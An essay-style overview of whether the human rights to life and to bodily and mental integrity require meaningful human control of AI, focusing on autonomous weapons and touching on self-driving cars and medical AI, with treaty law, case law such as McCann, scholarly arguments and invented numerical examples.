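# Do the rights to life and to bodily and mental integrity require human control of AI?

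## What the rights protect and what human control means

The human rights to life and to bodily and mental integrity protect people against wrongful death, bodily injury and interference with the mind. Since the early 2010s, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have argued about whether these rights also require humans to stay in control of machines that can kill, injure or treat people. The argument began with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It has since moved on to self-driving vehicles and medical AI.

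People can appeal to the right to life to argue for or against human control of AI. Opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to it when they ask that a person decide on each attack. Supporters of self-driving cars can appeal to it too, since human drivers get drunk and tired, and a state that has to protect life has some reason to prefer whatever kills fewer people on the road. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) raise both possibilities in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. One may doubt that removing human agency from decisions that affect people's rights is acceptable, and one may also suspect a duty to replace human operators wherever machines would protect people better. Which of these is correct depends on what the right covers, what control consists in, and the argument meant to connect the two.

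### The rights in the main treaties

The main global treaty protecting these rights is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Under article 6, every human being has an inherent right to life, the law must protect that right, and "[n]o one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life". Article 7 bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, including medical or scientific experiments on people who have not freely consented. States may suspend some Covenant rights in a public emergency, but not those in articles 6 and 7.

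The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights, covers similar ground. Where the Covenant uses the word "arbitrarily", article 2 of the Convention gives a closed list of exceptions. Apart from a court's death sentence, a death from the use of force is lawful only if the force was "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Article 8 protects private and family life. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the Convention, treats physical and psychological integrity as part of private life, although article 8 does not mention the body or the mind. Article 8 gives weaker protection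 than article 3, which has no exceptions. A public authority may interfere with private life if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for aims such as public safety, health or the rights of others.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is more direct. Article 3, as quoted on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' page *Article 3*, gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity" and requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology. However, the European Commission's *Know your rights* explains that the Charter binds the authorities of EU countries only when they implement EU law.

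The right to bodily integrity protects a person against anyone injuring or entering their body without consent or lawful justification. The right to mental integrity protects against harm to the mind, and against interference with it without consent. Lawyers disagree about how far the right to mental integrity extends, since ordinary persuasion also changes minds.

The difficult word in the right to life is "arbitrarily". The fullest interpretation of it is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018). The Committee is the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, and courts give its comments weight but are not bound by them. It says that a killing that breaks domestic or international law is generally arbitrary, but that a killing that complies with domestic law can be arbitrary too. Its other criteria are injustice, lack of predictability, lack of due process, and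 whether the killing was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The Committee applies these strictly even to self-defence, where a person may use potentially lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, only when other means have failed or seem inadequate, only as much as the threat requires, and only against the attacker.

These tests concern an act and its circumstances, and they leave open whether a human has to apply them (the Committee discusses autonomous weapons in a separate paragraph). People disagree about whether software can judge necessity or proportionality.

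The treaties impose negative duties, which forbid states from doing certain things, such as killing arbitrarily through their soldiers or police. They also impose positive obligations, which require states to take reasonable steps to protect a right from dangers that may come from criminals, companies, disease or bad roads. The UN Human Rights Committee requires "due diligence" against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private parties, and it names private transport companies and private hospitals among the bodies that states must supervise. It counts pervasive traffic accidents among the social conditions that states should address. But it requires only reasonable measures that do not burden the state disproportionately, so a state does not violate the right to life every time it fails to adopt a safer technology.

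The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry compiles from its case law, describes a similar structure. Article 2 contains a duty to protect life by law, a ban on intentional killing, and a procedural duty to investigate alleged breaches effectively. Survivors can also rely on the article. In accident cases, it applies to them if the activity was dangerous by nature and put their lives at real and imminent risk, or if their injuries were seriously life-threatening.

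Only states owe these duties directly, because the parties to the treaties are states. A state that fails to regulate a carmaker may violate article 6 of the Covenant, but the carmaker itself does not. It is unclear how much regulation is enough, even where no AI is involved. In a case about Portugal, available in the legal database Lexploria, the European Court limited the state's substantive duty to setting up rules that compel hospitals, private or public, to protect patients' lives. A partly dissenting opinion pointed out that the same judgment had elsewhere included supervision and enforcement in that duty. Another judgment in Lexploria, about a death on the road, required more of the state. It found that authorities at several levels had failed to act on one man's persistent unlawful conduct, and so had failed to make accident prevention work in practice. It did not require proof that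 the death would not have happened "but for" those failures. Presumably the same reasoning would apply to a state that knew an automated driving system was dangerous and left it on the road.

The rights discussed so far are legal, but much of the debate about AI concerns moral rights. A legal right exists because a lawmaking act established it, and it binds those the law addresses. A moral right, if there are such things, holds because there are good reasons for it, whether or not any state has recognised it, and it can bind an engineer or a company as much as a government. The drafters of the Covenant seem to have thought that legal rights rest on something like moral rights, since its preamble traces them to "the inherent dignity of the human person". But the two can differ, since someone may think that killing a person because a machine selected them wrongs that person, yet accept that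 no treaty forbids it. That view supports changing the law but does not show that states already break it.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" means, roughly, control by people who understand a system and its setting well enough to direct or stop it and to answer for what it does. Nobody has settled the exact standard. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Guglielmo Tamburrini note an early use of the phrase in a 2001/2002 text on robotic warfare. It became a political demand through the British NGO Article 36, which from 2013 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Abbink and colleagues find two premises behind the demand: machines should not apply force without any human control, and not every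 form of human control is enough.

Many governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban, partly because it let them avoid arguing over what an autonomous weapon is. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe the deadlock over definitions. The UK Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which Amoroso and Tamburrini thought put the whole problem off indefinitely. The US Department of Defense counted any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself after activation, which includes missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and arguably even landmines. Governments can ask how much control people should keep over a given weapon in a given use without choosing between these definitions.

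The phrase then spread. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work that applies it to automated vehicles, truck platoons, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation on social media. They also report the complaint that the concept is ill-defined, and it is easy to see why, because people can exercise control at very different points. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey, with five levels for weapons:

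1. A person picks the target and starts the attack.
2. A program proposes targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target, and a person has to approve the attack before it happens.
4. A program picks and attacks, while a person watches and can call it off.
5. A program does all of this alone, within goals that people set when they planned the mission or switched the weapon on.

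Levels 1 to 3 require a human act before each use of force. At levels 2 and 3, the program is a decision-support system, which recommends an action that a person then approves or rejects. At level 4, a person supervises the system and can stop it. At level 5, people control the system only through how engineers build and test it and where and when someone lets it operate.

The scale also applies fairly well to civilian life. A doctor who signs off a program's diagnosis is at level 3. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the test case of a car that can complete a whole trip under normal circumstances, but whose driver must stay alert throughout and take over on request. This is level 4. A car with no driver is at level 5.

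Amoroso and Tamburrini think level 5 cannot count as meaningful human control. Their default for weapons is level 1 or 2, and they would allow less control only where states agree on an exception for particular systems and uses, such as the supervised defence of a crewed site against incoming missiles. They reject a Dutch government position that control at the planning stage is enough. Such control may be enough for targets that people have identified and mapped beforehand, but they have in mind weapons like the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. They point out in their 2021 article that the enemy can move a radar from an empty area to somewhere near a school in that time.

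Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a different account of meaningful human control, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. Under the "tracing" condition, it must be possible to trace the system's behaviour and possible effects back to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and who has a proper technical and moral understanding of them. Neither condition requires anybody to act, or even to watch, at the moment of harm, so a well-designed driverless car might be under meaningful human control. If a car is badly designed, having a human supervisor might not be enough to meet the conditions.

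One might still expect that more human involvement means more control in practice. The trouble with this is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Suppose that a program recommends a wrongful action in a share *e* of all cases, and that the person who reviews its recommendations catches a share *c* of those errors. Then a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases still ends in a wrongful action. If the reviewer approves everything, *c* is zero and the results are exactly those of the machine alone, although a human being approved each one. (The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. A person who can veto a wrong decision can veto a right one.)

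Several things lower *c*. Abbink and colleagues mention the drone pilot who has a split second to decide and so relies heavily on the system's recommendation, and neural networks whose workings even their designers do not fully understand. Supervision at level 4 has a further problem, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, because automation bias gets worse when the person's only role is to override what the machine has already decided. As weapons get faster, they add, the supervisor may have only an illusion of control. Abbink and colleagues also quote Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who wrote in 2016 that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

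### Three arguments from rights to control

At least three arguments can lead from the rights to a requirement of human control, and Amoroso and Tamburrini assign the human a separate role for each. They write about war and draw on international humanitarian law (which governs the conduct of armed conflict), international criminal law and the idea of human dignity, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to the rights to life and integrity.

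According to the safety argument, the rights require human control because it prevents wrongful death or injury, and only where it does. The human is a "fail-safe actor" who steps in when engineered safeguards fail. Amoroso and Tamburrini support this by observing that machines and people err in different ways. In adversarial tests, where researchers craft inputs to fool a system, image classifiers had mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a soldier would not do. So even if a weapon did better than soldiers on average, a person might still catch some of its errors. On this argument, a state that gives up such a safeguard neglects a reasonable precaution against arbitrary killing.

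This argument fails in any setting where the evidence shows that human control does not reduce wrongful harm. Testing this often requires comparing the machine alone with the machine plus a person who can intervene, which studies that only compare machines with people do not do. Human control may fail the test because people intervene too late, or because their mistaken vetoes do more damage than their correct ones prevent. Combined with the positive obligation to protect life, the argument may then even become a reason to remove human control. The same argument can therefore give opposite results when the facts differ, which explains much of the puzzle about weapons and cars.

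The accountability argument starts from what must happen after a death. Article 2 of the Covenant requires an effective remedy for anyone whose rights a state has violated. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that investigations must aim to bring those responsible to justice, and that a potentially unlawful killing normally calls for a criminal investigation. If these duties require a person who can answer for the death, then a human must serve as an "accountability attractor", someone whose relation to the machine's act makes it fair to hold them responsible. Proponents fear a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because of how an automated system produced it. For example, a commander might have been unable to foresee a bizarre perceptual error, and the programmers unable to test the weapon on every possible battlefield. War crimes generally require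 intent or knowledge, and in such a case perhaps nobody had either.

There are two ways to defeat this argument. One is to show that a person can fairly answer for a death without having controlled the particular act. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who disagree with her, Susanne Burri places responsibility on the commander who deploys a weapon where the conditions for permissible killing are not met. The other is to deny that the right requires holding an individual responsible. Perhaps a thorough investigation and state compensation regardless of fault would satisfy it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply, as their version of the argument requires, that compensation cannot replace the punishment of individuals, which publicly marks an act as wrong.

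In the human-decision argument, the right itself includes a claim to have a person make the decision. The human is a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that decisions about people's lives and bodies come from a moral agent and not from an artefact. Amoroso and Tamburrini build on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it deeply disrespectful that when an autonomous weapon attacks there is, in some fundamental sense, "no one who decides whether the target of the attack should live or die". On this view, using a weapon that never hit the wrong target would still wrong the people it killed. The argument could also apply widely. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend it to physical integrity and even to property in armed conflict, and anyone applying it to medicine or traffic must explain why it does not rule out automatic defibrillators or airbags.

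This argument does not rest on casualty figures, so they cannot refute it. An opponent could instead reject the premise that the right includes a claim about who decides. Burri does so by arguing that a robot that attacks an enemy combatant as programmed shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to the prey it hunts. An opponent could also accept the premise and hold that a human did decide, namely whoever designed or deployed the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves allow that some limited forms of autonomous targeting seem compatible with dignity. It then matters whether the human decision must specify a particular person, a type of target, or only an area and a length of time.

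## Arbitrary killing: whether autonomous weapons make too many wrongful deaths

Applied to weapons, the safety argument has roughly these steps:

1. A killing is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless it passes the legal tests for the use of force.
2. Those tests call for judgment about particular people in particular circumstances.
3. Machines lack that judgment.
4. Therefore a human must apply the tests before a weapon uses force.

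The conclusion does not follow unless we also assume that soldiers and police officers have the missing judgment and use it in a firefight. Even if they do, an army could avoid the problem by sending its autonomous weapons only to places where the tests are easy to pass, such as a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping. The tests also require different amounts of judgment from police and soldiers, because the two work under different rules.

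### Policing

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives a detailed version of the argument. The report is advocacy, since Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But it takes its tests from UN standards of 1979 and 1990 on police use of force, and a police killing has to pass all of them.

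Under the necessity test, officers may fire only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a comparably grave danger. Companies already sell video software that they claim can spot a weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that such software may miss the tone of voice or facial expression from which an officer can judge whether the person means to use the weapon. People may also behave differently in front of a machine. Someone unsure how to show a robot that they are harmless may look frightened, and the software may classify that fear as a threat.

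The proportionality test requires officers to match their force to the seriousness of the offence and to what they are trying to achieve. They consider the suspect's background, mental state and demands, and Human Rights Watch doubts that any programming or training data could prepare a machine for every combination of these. Lethal force must also be a last resort, so officers should first try to talk the person down. Human Rights Watch sees little prospect "at present" of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human could.

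The chapter on the right to life is more cautious than the summary at the front. The chapter says only that it "seems unlikely" that machines will ever interpret human behaviour as well as people do, while the summary says that machines' use of force "would be arbitrary and unlawful". The safety argument supports only the cautious version, because it relies on a forecast about technology that could turn out to be wrong.

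A robot also has one advantage over a police officer: it has no life to defend. Officers often shoot because they fear for themselves, whereas a robot could wait until somebody else was in danger. However, a robot that an officer steers by remote control has the same advantage, so this is a reason to take the officer out of the line of fire, not to let software decide when to shoot.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a strict form of the necessity test to a planned operation in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, British Special Air Service soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA whom the authorities believed to be planning a car bombing. All three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car they had parked. An inquest jury found the killings lawful, but it had considered whether they were "reasonably justified", while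 the Court had to decide whether they were "absolutely necessary".

The European Court of Human Rights held, by ten votes to nine, that the killing of the IRA suspects breached their right to life. According to *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995), the security authorities had not allowed enough for possible errors in their intelligence, and had relied on it when deploying soldiers trained to use lethal force.

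*McCann* is a problem for the view that a human at the trigger is enough. Soldiers decided on the spot to fire, and they killed three unarmed people because they had been given wrong information. Critics of autonomous weapons can also use the case. If a police force programmed a machine to shoot anyone whose face matched a watch list, a court following *McCann* could ask what allowance the planners had made for mistakes in the list. A machine that fires on every match resembles a soldier whose training makes no allowance for a wrong briefing.

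### Armed conflict

The right to life still applies in war, where international humanitarian law largely determines which killings are arbitrary. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017) examines whether autonomous weapons can follow that law's rules, under the heading "can they do it?". Heyns had raised the issue at the UN in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He treats separately the question of whether machines should have power over life and death at all, which he thinks would remain even if they targeted perfectly.

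The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objects but not on civilians, the wounded or people who are surrendering. In one respect this rule is less demanding for a machine than the rules of policing, because a commander may target a whole category of people for their status or conduct without showing that each poses an immediate threat. Heyns accepts that it may be easier for machines to identify members of a declared hostile force. In most current wars, though, fighters are harder to identify. A man with a rifle may be an insurgent, a hunter or a policeman, and often only his behaviour shows which.

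The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Unlike proportionality in policing, it accepts that an attack may kill people who threaten nobody. No formula determines what is excessive. Lawyers appeal to common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. The value of a target also changes as the war goes on. Even Sassòli, who is open to these weapons, thinks in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that somebody would have to update them constantly with information about military advantage. If so, a person would still supply one side of the comparison.

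Armies must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian casualties. Heyns thinks machines might do relatively well here, because they can circle above a target and calculate the angle of attack that endangers the fewest people. But if a commander activated the weapon some time earlier, it may be too late to change the plan when a school bus turns up.

Heyns concludes that autonomous weapons could satisfy distinction in only limited cases and proportionality in fewer, though he expects the number of such cases to grow. The most promising cases are places without civilians. But he notes that the person who chose to send the weapon to such a place has already distinguished civilians from soldiers. Hitting no civilians there therefore doesn't show that the weapon can tell them apart itself.

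He does not demand perfection, since soldiers break these rules "in a disconcerting number of cases". He thinks machines should be compared with humans in the same situation, perhaps by a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which were the machine's. But he would examine machines more closely than he would the average soldier, just as people already expect more of medical specialists than of general practitioners, and more of airlines than of drivers. He adds that soldiers are mostly judged by other soldiers, who sympathise with them, so the standard they meet in practice is lower than the one in the rules.

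### Whether soldiers judge better

Several lawyers think that critics compare real machines with idealized soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the loop* (2013), judge the weapons by whether they comply with the rules that states have agreed on. Jensen (2020) calls the requirement for human judgment erroneous in the title of his paper, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*. Heller went further in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), calling it "only a matter of time" before machines comply better than soldiers ever will.

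*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller 2022) describes the psychology behind this view in more detail. It gives the example of an incident in Afghanistan, where American soldiers saw women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area from which enemy forces had attacked before. The soldiers took the women for men because the women were not wearing their headscarves, which they were using to carry the grass. The soldiers also took the sickles for guns, and inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. They killed one person and injured four.

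To get this right, a soldier or a machine would have had to recognise ordinary clothing, the absence of any military sign, a sickle, and that someone was cutting grass. Stress, heat, noise and lack of sleep all make people worse at such tasks. Experiments have also found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Machines do not get tired or frightened, and Trabucco and Heller add that they would not assume a vehicle was hostile merely because they expected to find the enemy. That last claim seems too generous, because a classifier can acquire much the same bias from training data in which most vehicles were hostile.

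Their figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that the United States lost. But these are shares of losses, and the share rises in a one-sided war because the enemy inflicts so little damage, even if soldiers make no more mistakes. Their more relevant figure, from a 2018 study by Larry Lewis, is that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but this does not give the number of mistakes per attack either.

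For machines, they cite PatScan, a security system that detects weapons on people passing through a doorway with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose, generously, that it is right about 95 per cent of both armed and unarmed people, and that one in every hundred passers-by is armed. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 who carry weapons and 495 of the 9,900 who do not. More than four in five of the people flagged would be unarmed. These errors do little harm at a doorway where a guard then searches the people flagged, but they could kill unarmed people if the system fired instead.

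*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes the related complaint that critics of these weapons treat reliability as one simple measure. The complaint also applies to the weapons' supporters.

Trabucco and Heller concede that machines lag behind people in judgment, and they adopt Sassòli's remedy of letting weapons attack only categories that are targetable "without question". An artillery piece might qualify, but a man in civilian clothes would not. In practice, this brings them closer to Human Rights Watch, which wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest. The two sides still disagree about whether a weapon that attacks only artillery also needs meaningful human control.

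If machines become better in some situations, Trabucco and Heller think the law will require armies to use them there. An attacker has to take all feasible precautions in choosing its means of attack, including the choice between a soldier and a machine. Heyns also accepts that commanders may have such a duty.

Some critics reject the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) altogether. Bo (2025) sets out to rebut the "humans vs. AWS" narrative. According to Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she finds such comparisons problematic "at a more conceptual level". Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), argue that states designed humanitarian law with human capacities and limitations in mind. On this view, the law and the people it governs suit each other even though both are flawed,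 and the law may not suit machines at all.

If "excessive" just means "excessive in the eyes of a reasonable commander", then perhaps a program cannot apply the rule, however few people it kills. But that would be an argument about what the law means or who should decide, not about safety. The safety argument is that human control prevents wrongful deaths, which already involves comparing humans with machines.

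### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An army has 1,000 targets and can attack them with a human-controlled system or an autonomous one. An error is an attack that wrongly kills one protected person, and all other attacks are lawful. The human-controlled system makes 40 errors.

Suppose that weapons under human control would mistakenly kill 40 people and an autonomous system would mistakenly kill 60. Human control would then save 20 people, so the safety argument supports it. But if engineers improved the software so that the autonomous system mistakenly killed only 25, human control would lead to 15 more deaths, and the same argument would count against it.

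The number of wrongful deaths also depends on the number of attacks. At 25 wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks, the autonomous system reaches 40 after 1,600 attacks. If it is so cheap that the army attacks 2,000 targets instead of 1,000, it wrongly kills 50 people, which is more than before even though each attack is safer.

Now suppose that 900 of the original 1,000 targets are in open country and 100 are in a town. The wrongful deaths might divide like this:

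| | Human control everywhere | Autonomous everywhere | Autonomous in open country, human control in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country (900 targets) | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Town (100 targets) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 13 |

Switching entirely to the autonomous system reduces the total by 15 but quadruples deaths in the town. The townspeople would have good reason to object, even though the average improves. The best result comes from using each system where it makes fewer errors, so here the safety argument requires human control in the town and counts against it elsewhere.

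The division need not be geographical. Human Rights Watch worries that errors would fall more heavily on people of colour or people with disabilities, for example because of biased training data. In that case an army could not avoid the problem just by choosing where to send the weapon.

### Judging a weapon like a bridge

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) compare deciding how many errors by autonomous weapons are acceptable to deciding how reliable a bridge must be. Nobody can build a bridge that will never collapse, so engineers and officials set a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it must have. They weigh the cost of building the bridge, its usefulness, the harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. They might require it to carry vehicles of up to five tons and survive moderate earthquakes, but not a once-in-300-years flood.

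For a weapon, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only people who are liable to attack. Simpson and Müller argue that this level need not be perfect, so a state could permissibly use a robot that it knows will sometimes kill civilians. (They are careful to say that such a death still transgresses the civilian's right. Who answers for it is a separate matter.)

One objection is that drivers crossing a bridge accept a small risk and get to the other side, whereas civilians never agreed to the robot and seem to get nothing from it. The robot's owners have protected their own soldiers by moving the risk onto those civilians. To show what would be wrong with this, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add two policies. In the example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will probably die.

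- Policy E lowers everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths.
- Policy F lowers the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises the risk of the other million to 1 in 100,000, which leaves 11.
- Policy G removes the risk for half the population and lowers it to 1 in a million for the other half, which leaves 10.
- Policy H lowers everyone's risk to 1 in two million, which also leaves 10.

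Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people worse off to benefit the rest. Simpson and Müller think robots could be like G instead. Soldiers on the side that owns the robots escape the risk entirely, while enemy civilians still face some risk, but less than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, but no available technology spreads the benefit equally between soldiers and civilians.

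Whether autonomous weapons cause too many wrongful deaths depends on what they are compared with. Simpson and Müller compare them with the human army that would otherwise fight, since the civilians are already living through a war. They argue that a civilian's risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots must be lower than the risk from the human army, and as low as is technologically feasible. They think some weapons could meet both conditions, such as robots that attack only armoured vehicles crossing a border, and they would have governments test and license them. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, is more optimistic and expects such weapons to reduce suffering in war overall.

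The first condition alone is too easy to meet, because it lets an army use worse robots the worse its soldiers behave. The second condition partly corrects this, and it can require human control. If having a competent person review the robot's targets is feasible and would lower *r*₂ further, sending the robot without a reviewer fails the test even though the robot does better than soldiers.

Simpson and Müller state the first condition for the enemy's civilians as a group. But they also hold that those who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it, which seems to require applying the condition separately to the people in the town. Using the autonomous system everywhere would then fail the condition, because for them it is the same as Policy F, but using it only in open country could pass.

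The two conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. Simpson and Müller accept that using robots might be wrong for other reasons, for instance because leaders who risk no soldiers may go to war too readily.

### When a person approves a list

Decision-support systems fall between the two systems in the example. Armies already use them extensively, and Human Rights Watch describes some of their weaknesses. Software that locates a target by mobile phone cannot get an exact position from cell towers, and it cannot establish who is carrying the phone. Other programs learn the characteristics of known people or objects and search a population for others that share them. Some cannot show which data led to a recommendation.

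Suppose a program of this sort lists 1,000 targets, 25 of them wrongly. A reviewer with drone footage, local informants and enough time might catch 15 of the errors, leaving ten people to be wrongly killed. A reviewer who sees only the program's screen cannot discover that a target gave his phone to his brother, and if she catches one error, 24 people will be wrongly killed.

Time pressure makes automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine, worse. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours at half an hour each, but about 17 hours at one minute each. If the army bought the software to attack more targets faster, it will be under pressure to keep each review closer to a minute. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) reports the criticism that undue deference to the machine makes this kind of human control only nominal.

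### What the evidence from the field can show

In its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says autonomous weapons are already used to attack missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that armies are loosening the limits on where they may use these weapons and against which targets, while also developing swarms and bringing AI into targeting.

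Trabucco and Heller reported in 2022 that Russia was using the Lancet and Ukraine the Punisher, drones that could attack without further human intervention. Operators normally supervised both drones, and it was unclear whether either had ever attacked fully autonomously.

A good record in the uses that the ICRC describes would be weak evidence that autonomous weapons can distinguish civilians from targets. Heyns's point about empty places applies, because even a weapon that could not recognise a civilian would kill none where none were present. The record would become informative only as armies moved the weapons into towns, where mistakes would start to kill civilians.

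The safety argument needs a comparison of machines and soldiers, but in 2022 Trabucco and Heller called systematic comparison of the two "entirely non-existent". They proposed to list the mental tasks that each rule of war requires, measure how well soldiers and machines perform them now, estimate how far each could improve, and then identify the situations in which one does better. Three years later, Shany and Shereshevsky still treated the comparison as a "crucial empirical question" and took no side.

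Even good data might not settle the question quickly. Suppose auditors examined 1,000 attacks by each of the two systems in the invented example and found 40 errors by one and 25 by the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to three percentage points, so the auditors could not quite rule out that the two systems were equally good. To count the errors, they would first have to establish who was killed in each of the 2,000 attacks.

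## The decision to kill as one that only a person may take

Even if the auditors get a clear answer that favours the machine, Heyns would still ask whether machines should hold power over life and death. Shany and Shereshevsky assume that an autonomous weapon follows the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. Anyone who accepts that assumption but still objects to the weapon has to explain what is wrong with killing a lawful target accurately.

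The human-decision argument offers an explanation. Its defenders word it differently, but most of them need something like these premises:

1. The right to life includes a claim about who decides on one's death and how, as well as a claim against wrongful killing.
2. Only a being that grasps the value of a life can decide in a way that meets this claim.
3. A machine does not grasp the value of a life.
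4. The earlier decision of the people who programmed or deployed the machine is not enough to meet the claim.

If all four are true, a weapon that picks its own human targets violates the right to life of everyone it kills, including enemy soldiers whom another soldier could lawfully have shot.

Few people would dispute premise 3 for existing weapons. Heyns thinks it will always be true, because machines lack both morality and mortality. If he is wrong and a machine one day understands what a death means, the argument gives no reason to stop it from deciding whether to kill. Most of the disagreement is about premises 1 and 4.

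Premise 1 concerns a right of the person killed, but some objections to killing by machine do not. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports a distinction that Amoroso and colleagues made in 2018. Some arguments concern the killer's duty not to take a life without considered judgment, and others concern a right of the target, who would have nobody to appeal to. The duty could exist without the right. For example, killing without thought might corrupt a society, which would be a good reason to avoid it but not a violation of the target's rights.

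### Justice, dignity and compassion

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that nobody can authorise a machine to kill without human deliberation. As Heyns presents the argument, people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to the decision, and they cannot delegate a power they do not have. A death caused without that deliberation is arbitrary and so violates the right to life, however accurate the shot. Asaro bases this on a general view of law, that a system of justice must by definition include human judgment. "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes", he writes in a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote.

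Heyns supports the point with an example from the courts. He thinks that even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's, people would still not accept that the computer dispensed justice. He calls it unthinkable that a computer should have final responsibility for a death sentence, or even a prison sentence.

But an enemy soldier is not on trial. He may be a conscript who has done nothing wrong, and nobody hears his side before shooting him. Heyns himself admits that decisions in war differ from those in court, because they respond to an emergency. The comparison with a court works better when an army hunts a particular person for what he has done, but then a human has usually chosen the target.

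Heller also denies that the law of war constantly calls for human judgment. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that its central rules mostly depend on visible facts such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, which is why soldiers can follow them. He allows for exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. If he is right, Asaro cannot infer from the content of the rules that only people may apply them. Asaro would have to say that a human should apply even a rule simple enough for a machine to apply perfectly.

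Heyns's version relies on dignity. He thinks that the right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological existence, and he draws on the African human rights system, whose Charter names dignity as a separate right. A person keeps the right to dignity even when the law allows someone to kill him. Heyns argues that an autonomous weapon violates this right because it treats the person as an object to destroy and leaves him no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

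Heyns writes "futile or not" because he accepts that in modern war the target often has no real chance to appeal to anybody. He wants to preserve the hope of mercy, which human warfare has never completely ruled out. He thinks a world without that hope would be bleaker, even for people whom no weapon ever attacks. This may be true, but then the harm is spread over everyone who knows about the weapons, and it is less clear that the person who dies has a special complaint.

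He also defends premise 4 by comparing the programmer to a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory. Such a law condemns everyone who meets certain criteria before anyone has looked at their cases. The UN Human Rights Committee, among others, considers this a violation of the right to life because a judge must be free to choose another punishment in the actual case. Likewise, whoever writes a targeting program or activates the weapon decides to kill "in advance, in the abstract", without knowing the circumstances in which it will fire.

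The comparison is only partly convincing. A mandatory death sentence is unjust because it ignores things about the prisoner that ought to count, such as his age or his part in the crime. The law of war lets soldiers ignore such things when they target members of the enemy's army. So a soldier who shoots at someone because of his uniform also applies a general rule, though he applies it at the last moment and can see whom he is shooting at.

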